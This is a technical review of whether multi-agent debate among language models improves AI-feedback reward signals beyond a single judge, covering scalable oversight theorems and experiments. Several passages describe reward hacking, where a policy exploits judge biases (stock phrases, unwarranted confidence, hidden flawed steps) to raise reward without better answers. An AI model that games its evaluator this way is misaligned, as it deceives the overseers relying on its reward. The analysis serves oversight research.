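# Does multi-agent deliberation add information that single-model AI feedback cannot recover?

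## AI feedback, deliberation and three meanings of information

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains language models with rewards based on a model's judgments instead of human ratings. Its main advantage is its low cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Its main weakness is that the judging model makes mistakes, which the model in training learns to exploit. One proposed remedy is deliberation, in which several model instances read and respond to one another before the verdict, as debaters, critics or members of a discussion group. Researchers disagree about whether this exchange supplies anything that one judge could not have worked out alone with the same amount of computation.

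### How AI feedback trains a model

The model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. A judge, usually another language model, reads the prompt and the answer along with an instruction, which may be a written principle of conduct or a question about whether the answer is correct. The judge's verdict is converted to a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with high numbers more likely. The cycle repeats with the next batch of prompts.

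The method began at the AI company Anthropic. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chose between them under a principle picked at random from a list of sixteen. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a network that scores individual answers, and then trained the assistant on its scores. The preference model's training data also included human judgements, with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness alongside about 183,000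 AI comparisons for harmlessness.

A year later, Lee and colleagues at Google ran the missing direct comparison between AI and human feedback. Human raters liked the summaries and helpful dialogues produced with both equally well. The team also tried a direct version without the preference model, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability $P(i)$ that the judge gives to each number $i$, $s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. In one experiment, the judge was the same checkpoint the policy started from, and the policy still improved. So a judge can be useful to a policy without knowing more than the policy does, which is relevant to the theorems about copies discussed later.

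In statistical terms, RLAIF replaces the probability that a human prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model, acting as judge, does (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Part of the judge's error is random, and repeated scoring averages it out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge votes eight times on each answer, so six favourable votes earn the policy a reward of 0.75. Repeated voting does not remove the judge's bias, which is error in the same direction every time.

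The policy learns to exploit the judge's bias. In reward hacking, the policy's reward rises through the judge's errors while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. Bai and colleagues reported an early case: with too much training, their models became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or attached stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. Hacking is hard to detect during training because the reward keeps rising. Kenton and colleagues therefore use mathematics problems with known answers, which they withhold from training and use to check the judge. They count a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth as reward hacking. The known answers also allow a separate run with verifiable reward, where a program checks the final answer against the solution. That run serves as an upper limit on what training with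 any judge could achieve.

How much this matters depends on whether the judge or the policy is more capable. A more capable judge can often solve the problem itself and compare answers. A weaker judge has to rely on the policy's account of its reasoning, and the policy can find answers whose flaws the judge cannot detect. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer, human or machine, can supervise a stronger system. Kenton and colleagues point out that it would be natural for developers to use the previous generation of a model to judge the next, and people evaluating a system more capable than themselves are in the same position. If deliberation helped only judges that were already strong enough to check the answers, it would save some effort but do little for oversight.

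### Debate, critique, discussion and their single-model rivals

Debate is older than RLAIF. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI as a training game in *AI safety via debate*. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to settle separately for each setting.

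Their illustration is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by the program AlphaZero is any good. But another copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, the first can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, where the novice need only count the score. (They also proved that, in an idealised setting, debate lets a limited judge settle much harder questions than it could check unaided.)

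Recent training work tends to give the two sides different roles, with a proposer answering the question and a critic assessing the answer. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the proposer's reward is the fraction $r$ of the judge's votes that it wins, and the critic's is $1-r$, so the critic gains only what the proposer loses. One variant adds a rebuttal by the proposer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer, which makes its role closer to checking the answer than to arguing against it.

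Critiques can also be used without a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques by imitating human examples, then gave the critiques to people looking for flaws in summaries. Nobody replied to the critiques, and the model was not rewarded for the verdict. The researchers expected critiques to help because it is easier to verify a flaw that someone has pointed out than to find one, and the same reasoning applies to every form of debate.

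Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no other model replies, though in some versions the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces this baseline to work by Michael and colleagues in 2023. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both a consultant randomly assigned a right or wrong answer and one that chose its own, which is called open consultancy. A consultant assigned a wrong answer misleads the judge by design. This makes it easier to beat, so beating it is weak evidence that a critic adds value. Open consultancy is the fairer baseline.

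The word "debate" also covers open discussion without a judge. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines a version in which each of $N$ models first answers the question separately. In every later round, each model reads its neighbours' latest answers and revises its own, and after $T$ rounds the most common answer wins. Setting $T=0$ gives a panel vote, in which the models don't read each other's answers before the majority decides. Any benefit of discussion must therefore appear as a difference between the results of the two procedures.

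A discussion may beat a single quick answer because it uses more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes longer thinking, panels and communication by what each model call reads. A thread is a series of model calls in which each call reads only the task and that thread's earlier output. One long thread is a model thinking longer. Many short threads combined by a mechanical vote are a panel, even if they use different models. Communication starts when a call reads another thread's output. By this test, the self-criticism in *Constitutional AI*, where a model reads its own answer and rewrites it in the same context, is longer thinking rather than deliberation. A judge reading a separate critic's objection counts as deliberation, even if the critic is the same model under another prompt.

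The models in a deliberation are often copies, meaning instances that share the same weights and differ only in prompt, role or random sampling. Kenton and colleagues use copies as proposer and critic, and a smaller model as judge. Copies may still differ in what they know if someone shows them different documents, and models with different weights may know much the same things if they learned from much the same text. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) makes the value of debate depend on this difference in knowledge, and proves in a simplified geometric model that debate has no value for models with the same training data. This suggests that debate between copies adds no information, but whether that is true depends on what "information" means.

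### Held, usable and surviving information

Suppose a policy writes proofs of 200 steps. Half of its proofs are sound, and the other half contain exactly one wrong step. A judge can reliably check any step, but has time for only ten. If it picks them at random, it catches a faulty proof one time in twenty. It does best by rejecting a proof when it finds an error and accepting it otherwise, which makes it right 52.5% of the time. Now suppose a critic, a copy of the policy, reads the proof and says that step 137 is wrong. The judge checks that step and rejects the proof if it finds an error. If the proof is sound, any step the critic names will pass the check, and the judge accepts the proof. With a critic that always finds the error when there is one, the judge is right every time, and it never has to accept the critic's claim without checking it.

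The critic has added nothing to the held information, meaning what the models' weights and inputs contain about the right answer, regardless of who can extract it. The proof was available from the start, and a reader with unlimited patience would have found the error. This is an instance of the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything available to a single model, and $M$ is any message computed from $C$, then $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) bases its case against multi-agent systems on this inequality, but also notes that the guarantee applies to a reader that makes perfect use of $C$, and that real models do not.

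What changed for the judge is the usable information, what a reader with limited computation can act on. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this a definition. Let $V$ be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to run. Let $H_V(Y|X)$ be the smallest average surprise about $Y$ that any rule in $V$ can achieve after reading $X$, and $H_V(Y)$ the same without reading anything. The usable information in $X$ is the difference:

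$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y|X)$$

If $V$ contains every possible rule, this reduces to the ordinary measure and the data processing inequality applies. With a restricted $V$ the inequality fails, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which completely determines the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it adds no new facts but makes the information usable. In the proof example, the full text carries one bit about whether the proof is sound. The judge can use about 0.03 of that bit unaided and all of it with the critic's pointer.

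Usable information in this sense can never be negative, because the definition assumes that the reader can ignore whatever it reads. But an actual judge is a particular model with fixed behavior, so a confident but wrong critique may sway it and leave its judgment worse than if it had read no critique. A critic, in turn, may be able to tell that an answer is flawed without being able to say where. Saunders and colleagues looked for this gap and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, so a judge cannot use it.

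The analysis so far has assumed a fixed policy. The surviving signal is the part of the reward that still tracks correctness after the policy has trained against that reward, and it can be much smaller than the initial signal. In the example without a critic, a sound proof always earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0.95 on average, so the policy gains only 0.05 by getting the mathematics right. It could gain the same amount by making the faulty step look unremarkable if the judge doesn't choose steps at random, and real judges probably don't. The critic widens the gap between sound and faulty proofs from 0.05 to 1, which gives the policy a stronger incentive to write sound proofs. That incentive lasts only while the critic keeps finding errors as the policy gets better at hiding them, and while the judge keeps checking. A critic rewarded for winning also has an incentive to claim errors in sound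 proofs. A judge that checks the claim will reject it, but one that only notes the objection might be misled.

The mechanism occurs in practice. Kenton and colleagues report a case in which the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. It set up a cubic equation that needed three positive roots, but tested only whether the cubic's derivative had real roots, which is a weaker condition. The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that the cubic has only one real root at the proposer's supposed minimum, so no three such numbers exist. The judge correctly ruled against the proposer.

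The proof example overstates how much a critic helps in one respect, because a single wrong step is enough to reject a proof. In these experiments the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed derivation can still end in the right number. After confirming a flaw, the judge may therefore still need to solve the problem itself, which a weak judge cannot do.

### When a single model recovers the signal

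A single model recovers the signal from deliberation if it reaches the same signal with the same compute. Compute can be measured in several ways, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, delay, number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Tran and Kiela hold only the thinking tokens equal, leaving out prompts and final answers. No experiment can match all six at once, but a claim in one direction does not require it. Showing that deliberation adds something over a given rival requires that the rival had at least as much of the resources in question, while a rival that does as well on the same resources or less is enough to show that it adds nothing. The panel vote in Choi and colleagues meets the second standard automatically, since it counts the answers the models gave before the discussion began.

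The sums can be surprising. Suppose $K$ models hold a discussion of $T$ rounds, counting the first separate answers as a round, and in each later round every model reads the others' previous messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that this uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer together. For five models that answer and then revise once, with prompts and answers of equal length, $k$ is 20. An equal-compute comparison thus sets the discussion against a panel of twenty, not the panel of five that the number of models suggests.

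In RLAIF, the judge's labels supply the reward, so the test is whether a single judge labels answers as accurately as a judge with a critic, and continues to do so as the policy trains. In the proof example, if the critic found the error by checking all 200 steps, a single judge given the critic's compute could have done the same and recovered everything. The critic adds information only if it finds errors that the judge would miss with the same compute, perhaps because the critic is the stronger model. But in that case the stronger model could score the answers alone, which may well be a better use of compute. The argument against this is that, in the scheme of Kenton and colleagues, the weak judge is the trusted party and the stronger model is the one whose answers need supervision.

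## Theorems that say copies of one model add nothing

The case against deliberation between copies rests on two mathematical arguments. One uses information theory to show a limit on what a group's messages can contain. The other treats discussion as a random process and calculates how each participant's belief changes on average. The proofs are short, and the main disagreement is over whether their premises hold when one language model judges another's work.

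### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela start from the data processing inequality, $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$, by which a group's messages $M$ cannot contain more information about the right answer $Y$ than the context $C$ from which the agents wrote them. This holds even when the agents sample their words randomly, as long as the messages depend on $Y$ only through $C$.

To get from information to mistakes, Tran and Kiela define $P_e(X)$ as the lowest error rate that any rule for guessing $Y$ could achieve by reading $X$ alone. They then show that an agent with $C$ can always imitate an agent with $M$. Let $\delta_M$ be a rule for guessing from messages, and let $q(m|c)$ be the probability that the group produces message $m$ in context $c$. The single agent draws a message from $q$ itself and applies $\delta_M$ to it:

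$$\delta_C(\hat y\,|\,c) = \sum_m q(m|c)\,\delta_M(\hat y\,|\,m)$$

A single agent that imitates the group is right exactly as often as the group. Imitation is one of the rules the single agent can use, so its lowest error rate cannot be higher than the group's, and $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$.

One model can imitate a debate among its copies almost literally, by writing the proposer's case, then the critic's objection, then the verdict, all in one context. Imitating a critic takes about as many tokens as running one. Tran and Kiela hold thinking tokens equal in their experiments, but the inequality in the proof includes no token budget.

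A more general version covers decisions of any kind. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, describe a group of agents as a network without loops. Every agent may read a common signal $B$, such as the prompt and some retrieved documents. An agent $v$ may also receive a private signal $Z_v$ from outside, such as the output of a tool. Everything else that moves through the network is a message, which an agent computes from what it has already received, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to the answer. The measure of quality is the Bayes risk, the lowest average loss that any decision rule can achieve with information $H$:

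$$V(H;\ell) = \inf_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(H),Y)]$$

The result also holds when the loss $\ell$ is something other than an error rate, such as a loss that penalizes accepting a faulty proof ten times as much as rejecting a sound one.

The central step is a lemma that $V(M;\ell) \ge V(H;\ell)$ whenever $M$ is generated from $H$ and unrelated randomness. Given $H$, each possible action has an expected loss. An agent that acts on $M$ is in effect choosing among those actions with some randomness, so its expected loss is an average of theirs and cannot be smaller than the smallest. A network that receives no new outside signals therefore cannot beat one ideal decision maker with access to everything the network received. If there are no private signals, all the agents are processing $B$, and designing the network amounts to choosing how to compress $B$.

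Ao and colleagues also quantify the loss from compression. If the decision maker is scored by squared error on its stated probability, the loss is the average squared gap between the probability it would state with the full evidence and the one it states after reading the message. Suppose the full evidence would make half of a batch of proofs 90% likely to be sound and the other half 60% likely, but a critic describes all of them as "probably sound". The decision maker's best estimate for each proof is then 75%. That differs from the full-evidence probability by 0.15 every time, which adds 0.0225 to its average squared error.

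Their framework also shows what escapes the limit. A signal that is not just a noisier version of another is the better one to have for at least one decision. Tool outputs and documents that only one agent has read can therefore help, as can a critic with different weights, provided that weights count as information. The last case matters for oversight because a strong critic's objection is not a function of anything a weak judge holds. The theorem still applies to the pair, but the comparison is then with an imaginary single agent that has both models' weights and inputs and uses them perfectly.

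### Readers that are not ideal

The definition of $P_e(C)$ allows every possible rule for reading $C$, including rules that no computer could run. A well-posed mathematics problem determines its own answer, so an ideal reader never makes a mistake, with or without a debate. The argument therefore implies only that debate can't improve on a perfect score, which doesn't show whether debate can help a judge that gets many of the problems wrong. The data processing argument and the theorem of Ao and colleagues both limit held information, but they limit usable information only for a reader with unlimited computation.

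In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a policy improved when trained with a judge that had the same weights the policy started from. The judge had no labels, so its verdicts could not add to the information about the right answers already in the model. Training changed how much of that information the policy used in its answers.

Tran and Kiela also analyze agents that use their context imperfectly. They write $\tilde C_\alpha = T_\alpha(C)$ for the context that an agent effectively uses, where $\alpha$ measures how much deletion, noise or distraction has damaged it. More damage never increases the information about $Y$ in $\tilde C_\alpha$. But the group's messages $M_\alpha = g_\alpha(C)$ come from the original context, so the data processing inequality guarantees that $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M_\alpha)$, but not that $I(Y;\tilde C_\alpha) \ge I(Y;M_\alpha)$. If the damage is severe enough, the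 messages may contain more information about $Y$ than a single agent's effective context does.

But when the group consists of copies of one model, the writer of each message has the same weaknesses as its reader. If every copy overlooked the same passages, all the messages would be functions of the same damaged context, and the inequality would apply again with $\tilde C_\alpha$ in place of $C$. Copies can gain from one another only if they miss different things, perhaps because each reads a shorter piece or looks for a different kind of fault.

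*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how far real models are from the ideal reader. In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to choose the right item to work on and the right kind of action at each step of a task. On ContextBench, a benchmark about code, it succeeded on 63.3% of steps with only its own limited view. When the researchers also gave it the full context, its accuracy fell to 29.4%, whereas an ideal reader would have ignored whatever didn't help. A short message from a much larger model raised accuracy to 77.5%.

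The result for copies is less encouraging. When the sender was the same model as the receiver, accuracy was 56.5%, which is better than with the raw context but worse than with no message at all. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark about using software tools, the pattern changed: the larger model's messages lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 65.3%, and the copy's messages raised it to 91.7%. (With only 72 steps in that test, the copy's advantage amounts to two steps.)

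Xie and colleagues also prove that a message can keep every relevant fact and still fail. For any degree of compression, they construct a task and a limited reader that makes no errors with the raw context but does little better than a coin flip with the compressed message. The construction establishes that this is possible and leaves open how common it is. For real readers, they give an accounting rule:

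$$\text{gain from compressing} = \text{tax saved} - \text{information omitted} - \text{mismatch}$$

The tax is the extra burden that the raw context places on the reader, such as distraction. The mismatch is how much harder the message is to use than the raw context, and it is negative if the message is easier. So deliberation doesn't necessarily help when the reader isn't ideal. A pointer to the faulty step may help a weak judge, but the judge may also be unable to follow a correct objection.

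Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn context damage into a prediction about when splitting up a task pays. In their model, a single agent's context grows with every step. A chain of fresh agents avoids the growth but loses something each time one agent hands a summary to the next. If accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the context, the single agent is never worse, which is the conclusion of both Tran and Kiela and Ao and colleagues. If the loss per step rises by $\lambda$ for each token of context, a chain with one step per agent wins once the number of steps $L$ satisfies

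$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

where $h$ is the loss at each handoff, $s$ the length of the summary and $k$ the number of tokens that each step adds. On a task of reconciling a ledger, with five steps per agent, their measurements put the crossover at a depth of 10, and the chain did win at all the depths they ran, which were 20, 50 and 100.

This probably does not help the case for deliberation, though. Anchan and Sen remark that on tasks with parallel branches, a single agent gets the same benefit by clearing its context between branches, and that the second agent is incidental. Damage from long contexts is a good reason to keep contexts short, but it is a reason for debate only if a single model cannot keep its own context short.

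### The martingale argument

The theorem of Choi and colleagues concerns open discussion without a judge. In it, an agent's belief is a list of positive weights $\alpha$, one for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights (a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one), then draws an answer using those probabilities. Over both draws, the probability of each answer is its share of the total weight. If there are two possible answers, an agent with weight 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one is right with probability 0.6.

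In each round, agent $i$ counts how many of its peers gave each answer in the previous round and adds the counts $c_{i,t}$ to its weights:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Suppose the agent with weights (3, 2) reads answers from five peers, each right with probability 0.6. The expected number of right answers is three, so the agent's expected new belief is $(3+3)/(5+5) = 0.6$, the same as before. Any particular discussion can still change its belief. With probability 34%, four or five peers are right and the belief rises to 0.7 or 0.8. With probability 32%, two or fewer are right and it falls, possibly as far as 0.3.

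A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The general proof uses the same arithmetic. If the agent has belief $p$ and total weight $S$, and reads $n$ answers from peers whose average belief is also $p$, its expected new belief is $(pS + np)/(S+n) = p$.

Choi and colleagues conclude that essentially all of a panel's gain in accuracy comes from the vote. If five copies answer independently and each is right with probability 0.6, a majority of them is right 68.3% of the time. They prove that the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows, provided that the right answer is the copies' most likely one. Discussion does not change each copy's average accuracy.

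That does not quite prove that discussion cannot improve on a vote. Anchan and Sen point out that conserving the average belief doesn't fix the accuracy of a decision that depends on a threshold. Suppose the five copies in the example read all five answers, including their own. After one round they share a new belief somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and a second vote is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less than the first, because the discussion has made their answers correlated. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a bound on the vote's error rate, $N$ answers with correlation $\rho$ count for only $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Here one round raises $\rho$ from 0 to 0.05, so the five answers count for about four.

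If the copies lean towards the wrong answer instead, with weights (2, 3), the same round raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem by describing it as proof that debate cannot surpass a majority vote in expectation. But such a small gain, on questions that the copies mostly get wrong, does little to support debate.

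The more serious doubts are about the theorem's premises. One premise is that an agent's peers are, on average, no better informed than it is. Choi and colleagues show that this holds for identical copies that all read one another. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own previous answer, so by the same proof, a single model that reviews its own work gains nothing on average. Yet Ao and colleagues note that reasoning models can improve by spending more computation on the same evidence. The theorem's account of belief leaves out whatever makes longer thinking useful, so the theorem gives no grounds for preferring longer thinking to discussion.

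If the agents differ, their expected beliefs change. For example, if a judge with weights (3, 2) and a critic with weights (4, 1) both read both answers, the judge's expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to about 0.63, and the critic's falls from 0.8 to about 0.77. Their average stays at 0.7, and Choi and colleagues prove that the average never changes when all the agents have the same total weight and all read one another. In a discussion that ends in a vote, the stronger agent's loss offsets the weaker agent's gain. In RLAIF, only the judge's verdict becomes the reward, so only the judge's gain counts.

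The martingale theorem's most important premise is that agents count votes and ignore reasons. In the earlier example of the 200-step proof, the critic's claim that step 137 is wrong would count as one vote for "faulty", the same as a guess. A judge that checks step 137 does not update this way. Zhu and colleagues, who build on the same model, list the reduction to counting among its limitations. The theorem therefore limits usable information only for an agent that considers others' conclusions but not their arguments.

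Some models may be close to that kind of reader. In most of Choi and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly level from round to round. For one model, though, it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, a steeper decline than a martingale would predict.

### Making belief drift towards the truth

Two extensions from 2026 keep the Dirichlet weights but change the update. Zhu and colleagues have each agent state its confidence along with its answer, and each answer adds that confidence, rather than a full vote, to the weights of the agent reading it. They add the assumption that the share of total confidence placed on right answers is larger than the share of answers that are right. They derive that the expected belief rises from round to round, which makes the process a submartingale.

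In the running example, suppose peers state a confidence of 0.9 when they are right and 0.5 when they are wrong. One round then raises the agent's expected belief from 0.6 to about 0.65. The improvement comes from the copies' existing sense of when they are likely to be right, which a plain vote discards. But a single model could use that sense too, by sampling five answers with confidences and adding up the confidence behind each answer. Confidence-weighted debate has to outperform this method, which needs no exchange. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gained between 0.2 and 4 percentage points over an ordinary majority vote, depending on the test.

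They also propose starting the debate from more varied answers, by drawing ten answers instead of five and keeping the five that differ most. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%. The discussion itself is unchanged, so the martingale still applies to it. Their proof that the method helps assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows, which seems doubtful. If six of ten draws agree on the right answer, selecting for variety discards some of the agreement that a vote relies on. The five extra draws could also have gone into a larger panel.

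Liu and colleagues add a term for critique. After reading the others, an agent forms its own assessment $\beta$ of what it has read, and updates by

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha_{\text{old}} + \beta + w\,c$$

where $w$ is the importance it gives to the vote count $c$. Let $m$ be the total weight that the critique hands out. The critique has an advantage $\delta$ if it puts more on the right answer than the agent's existing belief would, that is, $\delta = \mathbb{E}[\beta^{(1)}] - m\,p$. If the peers are otherwise no better informed than the agent, its expected belief rises in each round by

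$$\frac{\delta}{\lVert\alpha\rVert + m + w\,n}$$

where $\lVert\alpha\rVert$ is the agent's total weight before the update and $n$ the number of answers it reads.

Suppose the agent with weights (3, 2) adds a weight of 2 in its critique, with 1.6 on the right answer. If it had split that weight according to its existing belief, it would have put 1.2 there, so $\delta$ is 0.4. With five peers and $w=1$, the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.63. Later gains are smaller because the weights accumulate, so each new round changes the belief less. Ten rounds with the same advantage bring the belief to 0.73, and another ten only to 0.76. Liu and colleagues prove that their lower bound on the total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the copies' answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote. They offer this as an explanation of why debates often improve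 at first, peak early and then get worse.

The formula also implies that if the agent ignores the vote count ($w=0$), the same critique takes its belief to 0.66 in one round instead of 0.63. Counting the votes of equally informed copies only dilutes the critique. The agent needed its peers only if their reasoning contained something it would not have thought of. The advantage may instead have come from a second look at the problem, which the agent could have taken alone. The theorem assumes a positive $\delta$, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

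In both extensions, the advantage comes from training on problems with known answers. Zhu and colleagues reward a model for being confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong, and Liu and colleagues use verifiable rewards to train a model to choose well between conflicting solutions. In Ao and colleagues' terms, this training adds a new signal from outside before the discussion begins. RLAIF is meant for tasks without known answers, where a model could learn to critique only from the judge's verdicts. $\delta$ could then grow when measured by those verdicts while shrinking when measured by the truth.

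None of these theorems includes a policy that adapts to its reward, so they don't limit the surviving signal. The upward drift is vulnerable to such adaptation, because a policy whose reward depends on a judge that trusts confident answers can earn more reward by sounding confident when it is wrong. If the confidences in the example were reversed, with 0.5 for right answers and 0.9 for wrong ones, one round of discussion would lower the expected belief in the right answer from 0.6 to about 0.55.

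## A theorem that ties the value of debate to differences in knowledge

Ao and colleagues showed that a critic with different weights can escape their limit, but they did not calculate how much it would help. In what appears to be the only formal comparison of debate with RLAIF so far, Young derives exactly how much two debating models can improve on the better of the two working alone.

### Knowledge as a set of directions

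A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Some properties of texts, such as harmfulness, correspond roughly to directions in that space. Young assumes that the quality of an answer does too. An arrow $w$ of length 1 represents the principle that the judge applies, and the score of an answer $y$ is how far its arrow $h(y)$ extends in the direction of $w$, written $K(y) = \langle w, h(y)\rangle$.

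Each model can produce only answers whose arrows lie in its own subspace, a flat region through the origin such as a line or a plane. The subspace represents what the model knows. If all answers have arrows of length 1, as the formulas implicitly require, a model's best answer is the arrow in its subspace closest in direction to $w$. Its score is the length of the shadow that $w$ casts on the subspace, which is 1 if $w$ lies in the subspace and 0 if $w$ is perpendicular to it.

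Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any arrow in one and any arrow in the other. The second is the smallest angle between arrows perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, with as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. A floor and a wall are perpendicular and share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

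For debate, Young assumes that the two models can reach any answer that combines arrows from both subspaces. The debate score is then the length of $w$'s shadow on the combined space. In the example of the floor and the wall, the combined space is the whole room.

### How much the second model adds

Let $K$ be the solo score of the better model, A. The other model, B, adds some directions perpendicular to everything in A's subspace, and $\eta$ is the length of $w$'s shadow on those. It measures the value of what only B knows. The two shadows are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the debate score is $\sqrt{K^2+\eta^2}$, and the advantage of debate is

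$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2+\eta^2} - K$$

With $K = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the debate score is 0.806, a gain of about 0.006. Raising $\eta$ to 0.6 raises the score to 1 and the gain to 0.2. Six times as much private knowledge therefore produces about 32 times the gain, because the debate score is $\sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2}$, which is barely larger than $K$ when $\eta$ is small compared with $K$.

When $\eta$ is small compared with $K$, the gain is about $\eta^2/2K$, so halving the private knowledge cuts the gain to a quarter. When $\eta$ is much larger than $K$, the gain is about $\eta$. Young calls the change from the quadratic to the linear regime a phase transition, though the curve is smooth, and concludes that debate is unlikely to justify its overhead in the quadratic regime but is essential in the linear one.

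However, the linear regime is hard to reach. B is the weaker model, so its solo score is at most $K$. If the subspaces are perpendicular, $\eta$ equals that score, so $\eta$ is also at most $K$ and the gain is at most 0.29. For $\eta$ to be much larger than $K$, both models must score poorly alone but well together. If all the principal angles equal $\theta$, $\eta$ is at most $K/\tan(\theta/2)$, so it can reach five times $K$ only at angles below 23°. Debate would then be essential only for models whose subspaces are close together, which is the opposite of what Young's argument suggests.

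Young derives the link between angles and advantage from a special case in which $w$ extends equally far along every principal direction of both models. In this case, $\eta = K\tan(\theta/2)$, and debate improves on the solo score by 0.4% at an angle of 10°, by 15% at 60° and by 41% at 90°. Principal angles cannot exceed 90°, where $\tan(\theta/2)$ is only 1, and no score can exceed 1. The advantage is therefore bounded, although Young writes that it "grows without bound" as the angles approach 90°.

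Outside that special case, the size of the angle may not matter at all. Suppose A's subspace is a line along the first axis of a plane, $w$ is (0.8, 0.6), and B's subspace is a line at an angle $\theta$ to A's, tilted away from $w$. Any two different lines span the plane, so $\Delta$ is 0.2 at both 90° and 1°, and drops to zero only at 0°. To reach the best answer at 1°, the debaters would have to add about 35 copies of A's unit vector and subtract about 34 of B's. It is hard to imagine an exchange of arguments that does this, and it would magnify any noise just as much. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply Young's prediction that debate gradually loses its value as models become more alike, which also needs something like the special case.

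### Pooling by definition

The algebra behind the closed form is correct, but its relevance depends on whether the debate score describes a debate. Young justifies the score by saying that at equilibrium, debate can access any output representable in either model's subspace. But the best answer in either subspace is the better model's best answer, which would make the advantage zero for every pair of models. A positive advantage requires answers that mix the two subspaces and belong to neither. Young includes such answers by defining the debate score on the combined space, without modeling any turns, arguments or verdicts.

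So $\Delta$ is the value of pooling two models' knowledge perfectly. A single model might achieve the same gain without debate if it were trained on both sets of data or had read the other model's documents. Young describes $\Delta$ as "the ceiling of debate's value, not its floor", and it is more convincing as an upper limit than as a measure of what debate adds. Debate might even exceed that limit, because Young allows that a model may be able to represent more after reading its opponent's argument.

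The same definition is a problem when only one debater knows the best answer. If that answer lies in one model's subspace, the model reaches it alone, and the advantage of debate is zero because Young measures it from the better model's score. Yet this case is perhaps the most important one for oversight, and Young presents it as a way to draw out knowledge that a model holds but does not report.

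Young's example of one-sided knowledge avoids this only because each model knows half of the answer, so the knowledge isn't one-sided. A's and B's subspaces are at right angles, and $w$ points midway between them. Each model scores 0.71 alone, and the combined space contains an answer that scores 1. Young concludes that A reveals this answer at equilibrium, but A cannot express it because it lies in neither subspace. The proof also doesn't define payoffs for the debaters, so the equilibrium is undefined.

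The definition leaves out the benefit of choosing the right model for each question. Suppose a medical model scores 0.9 on medical questions and 0.5 on legal ones, and a legal model does the reverse. On an even mixture, each averages 0.7, while choosing the right model every time would average 0.9. Young's baseline is the better model for each $w$, so it already includes this choice. In practice, a judge has to make it. A perfect judge could score the two answers separately, but a weak judge might need to see the models argue.

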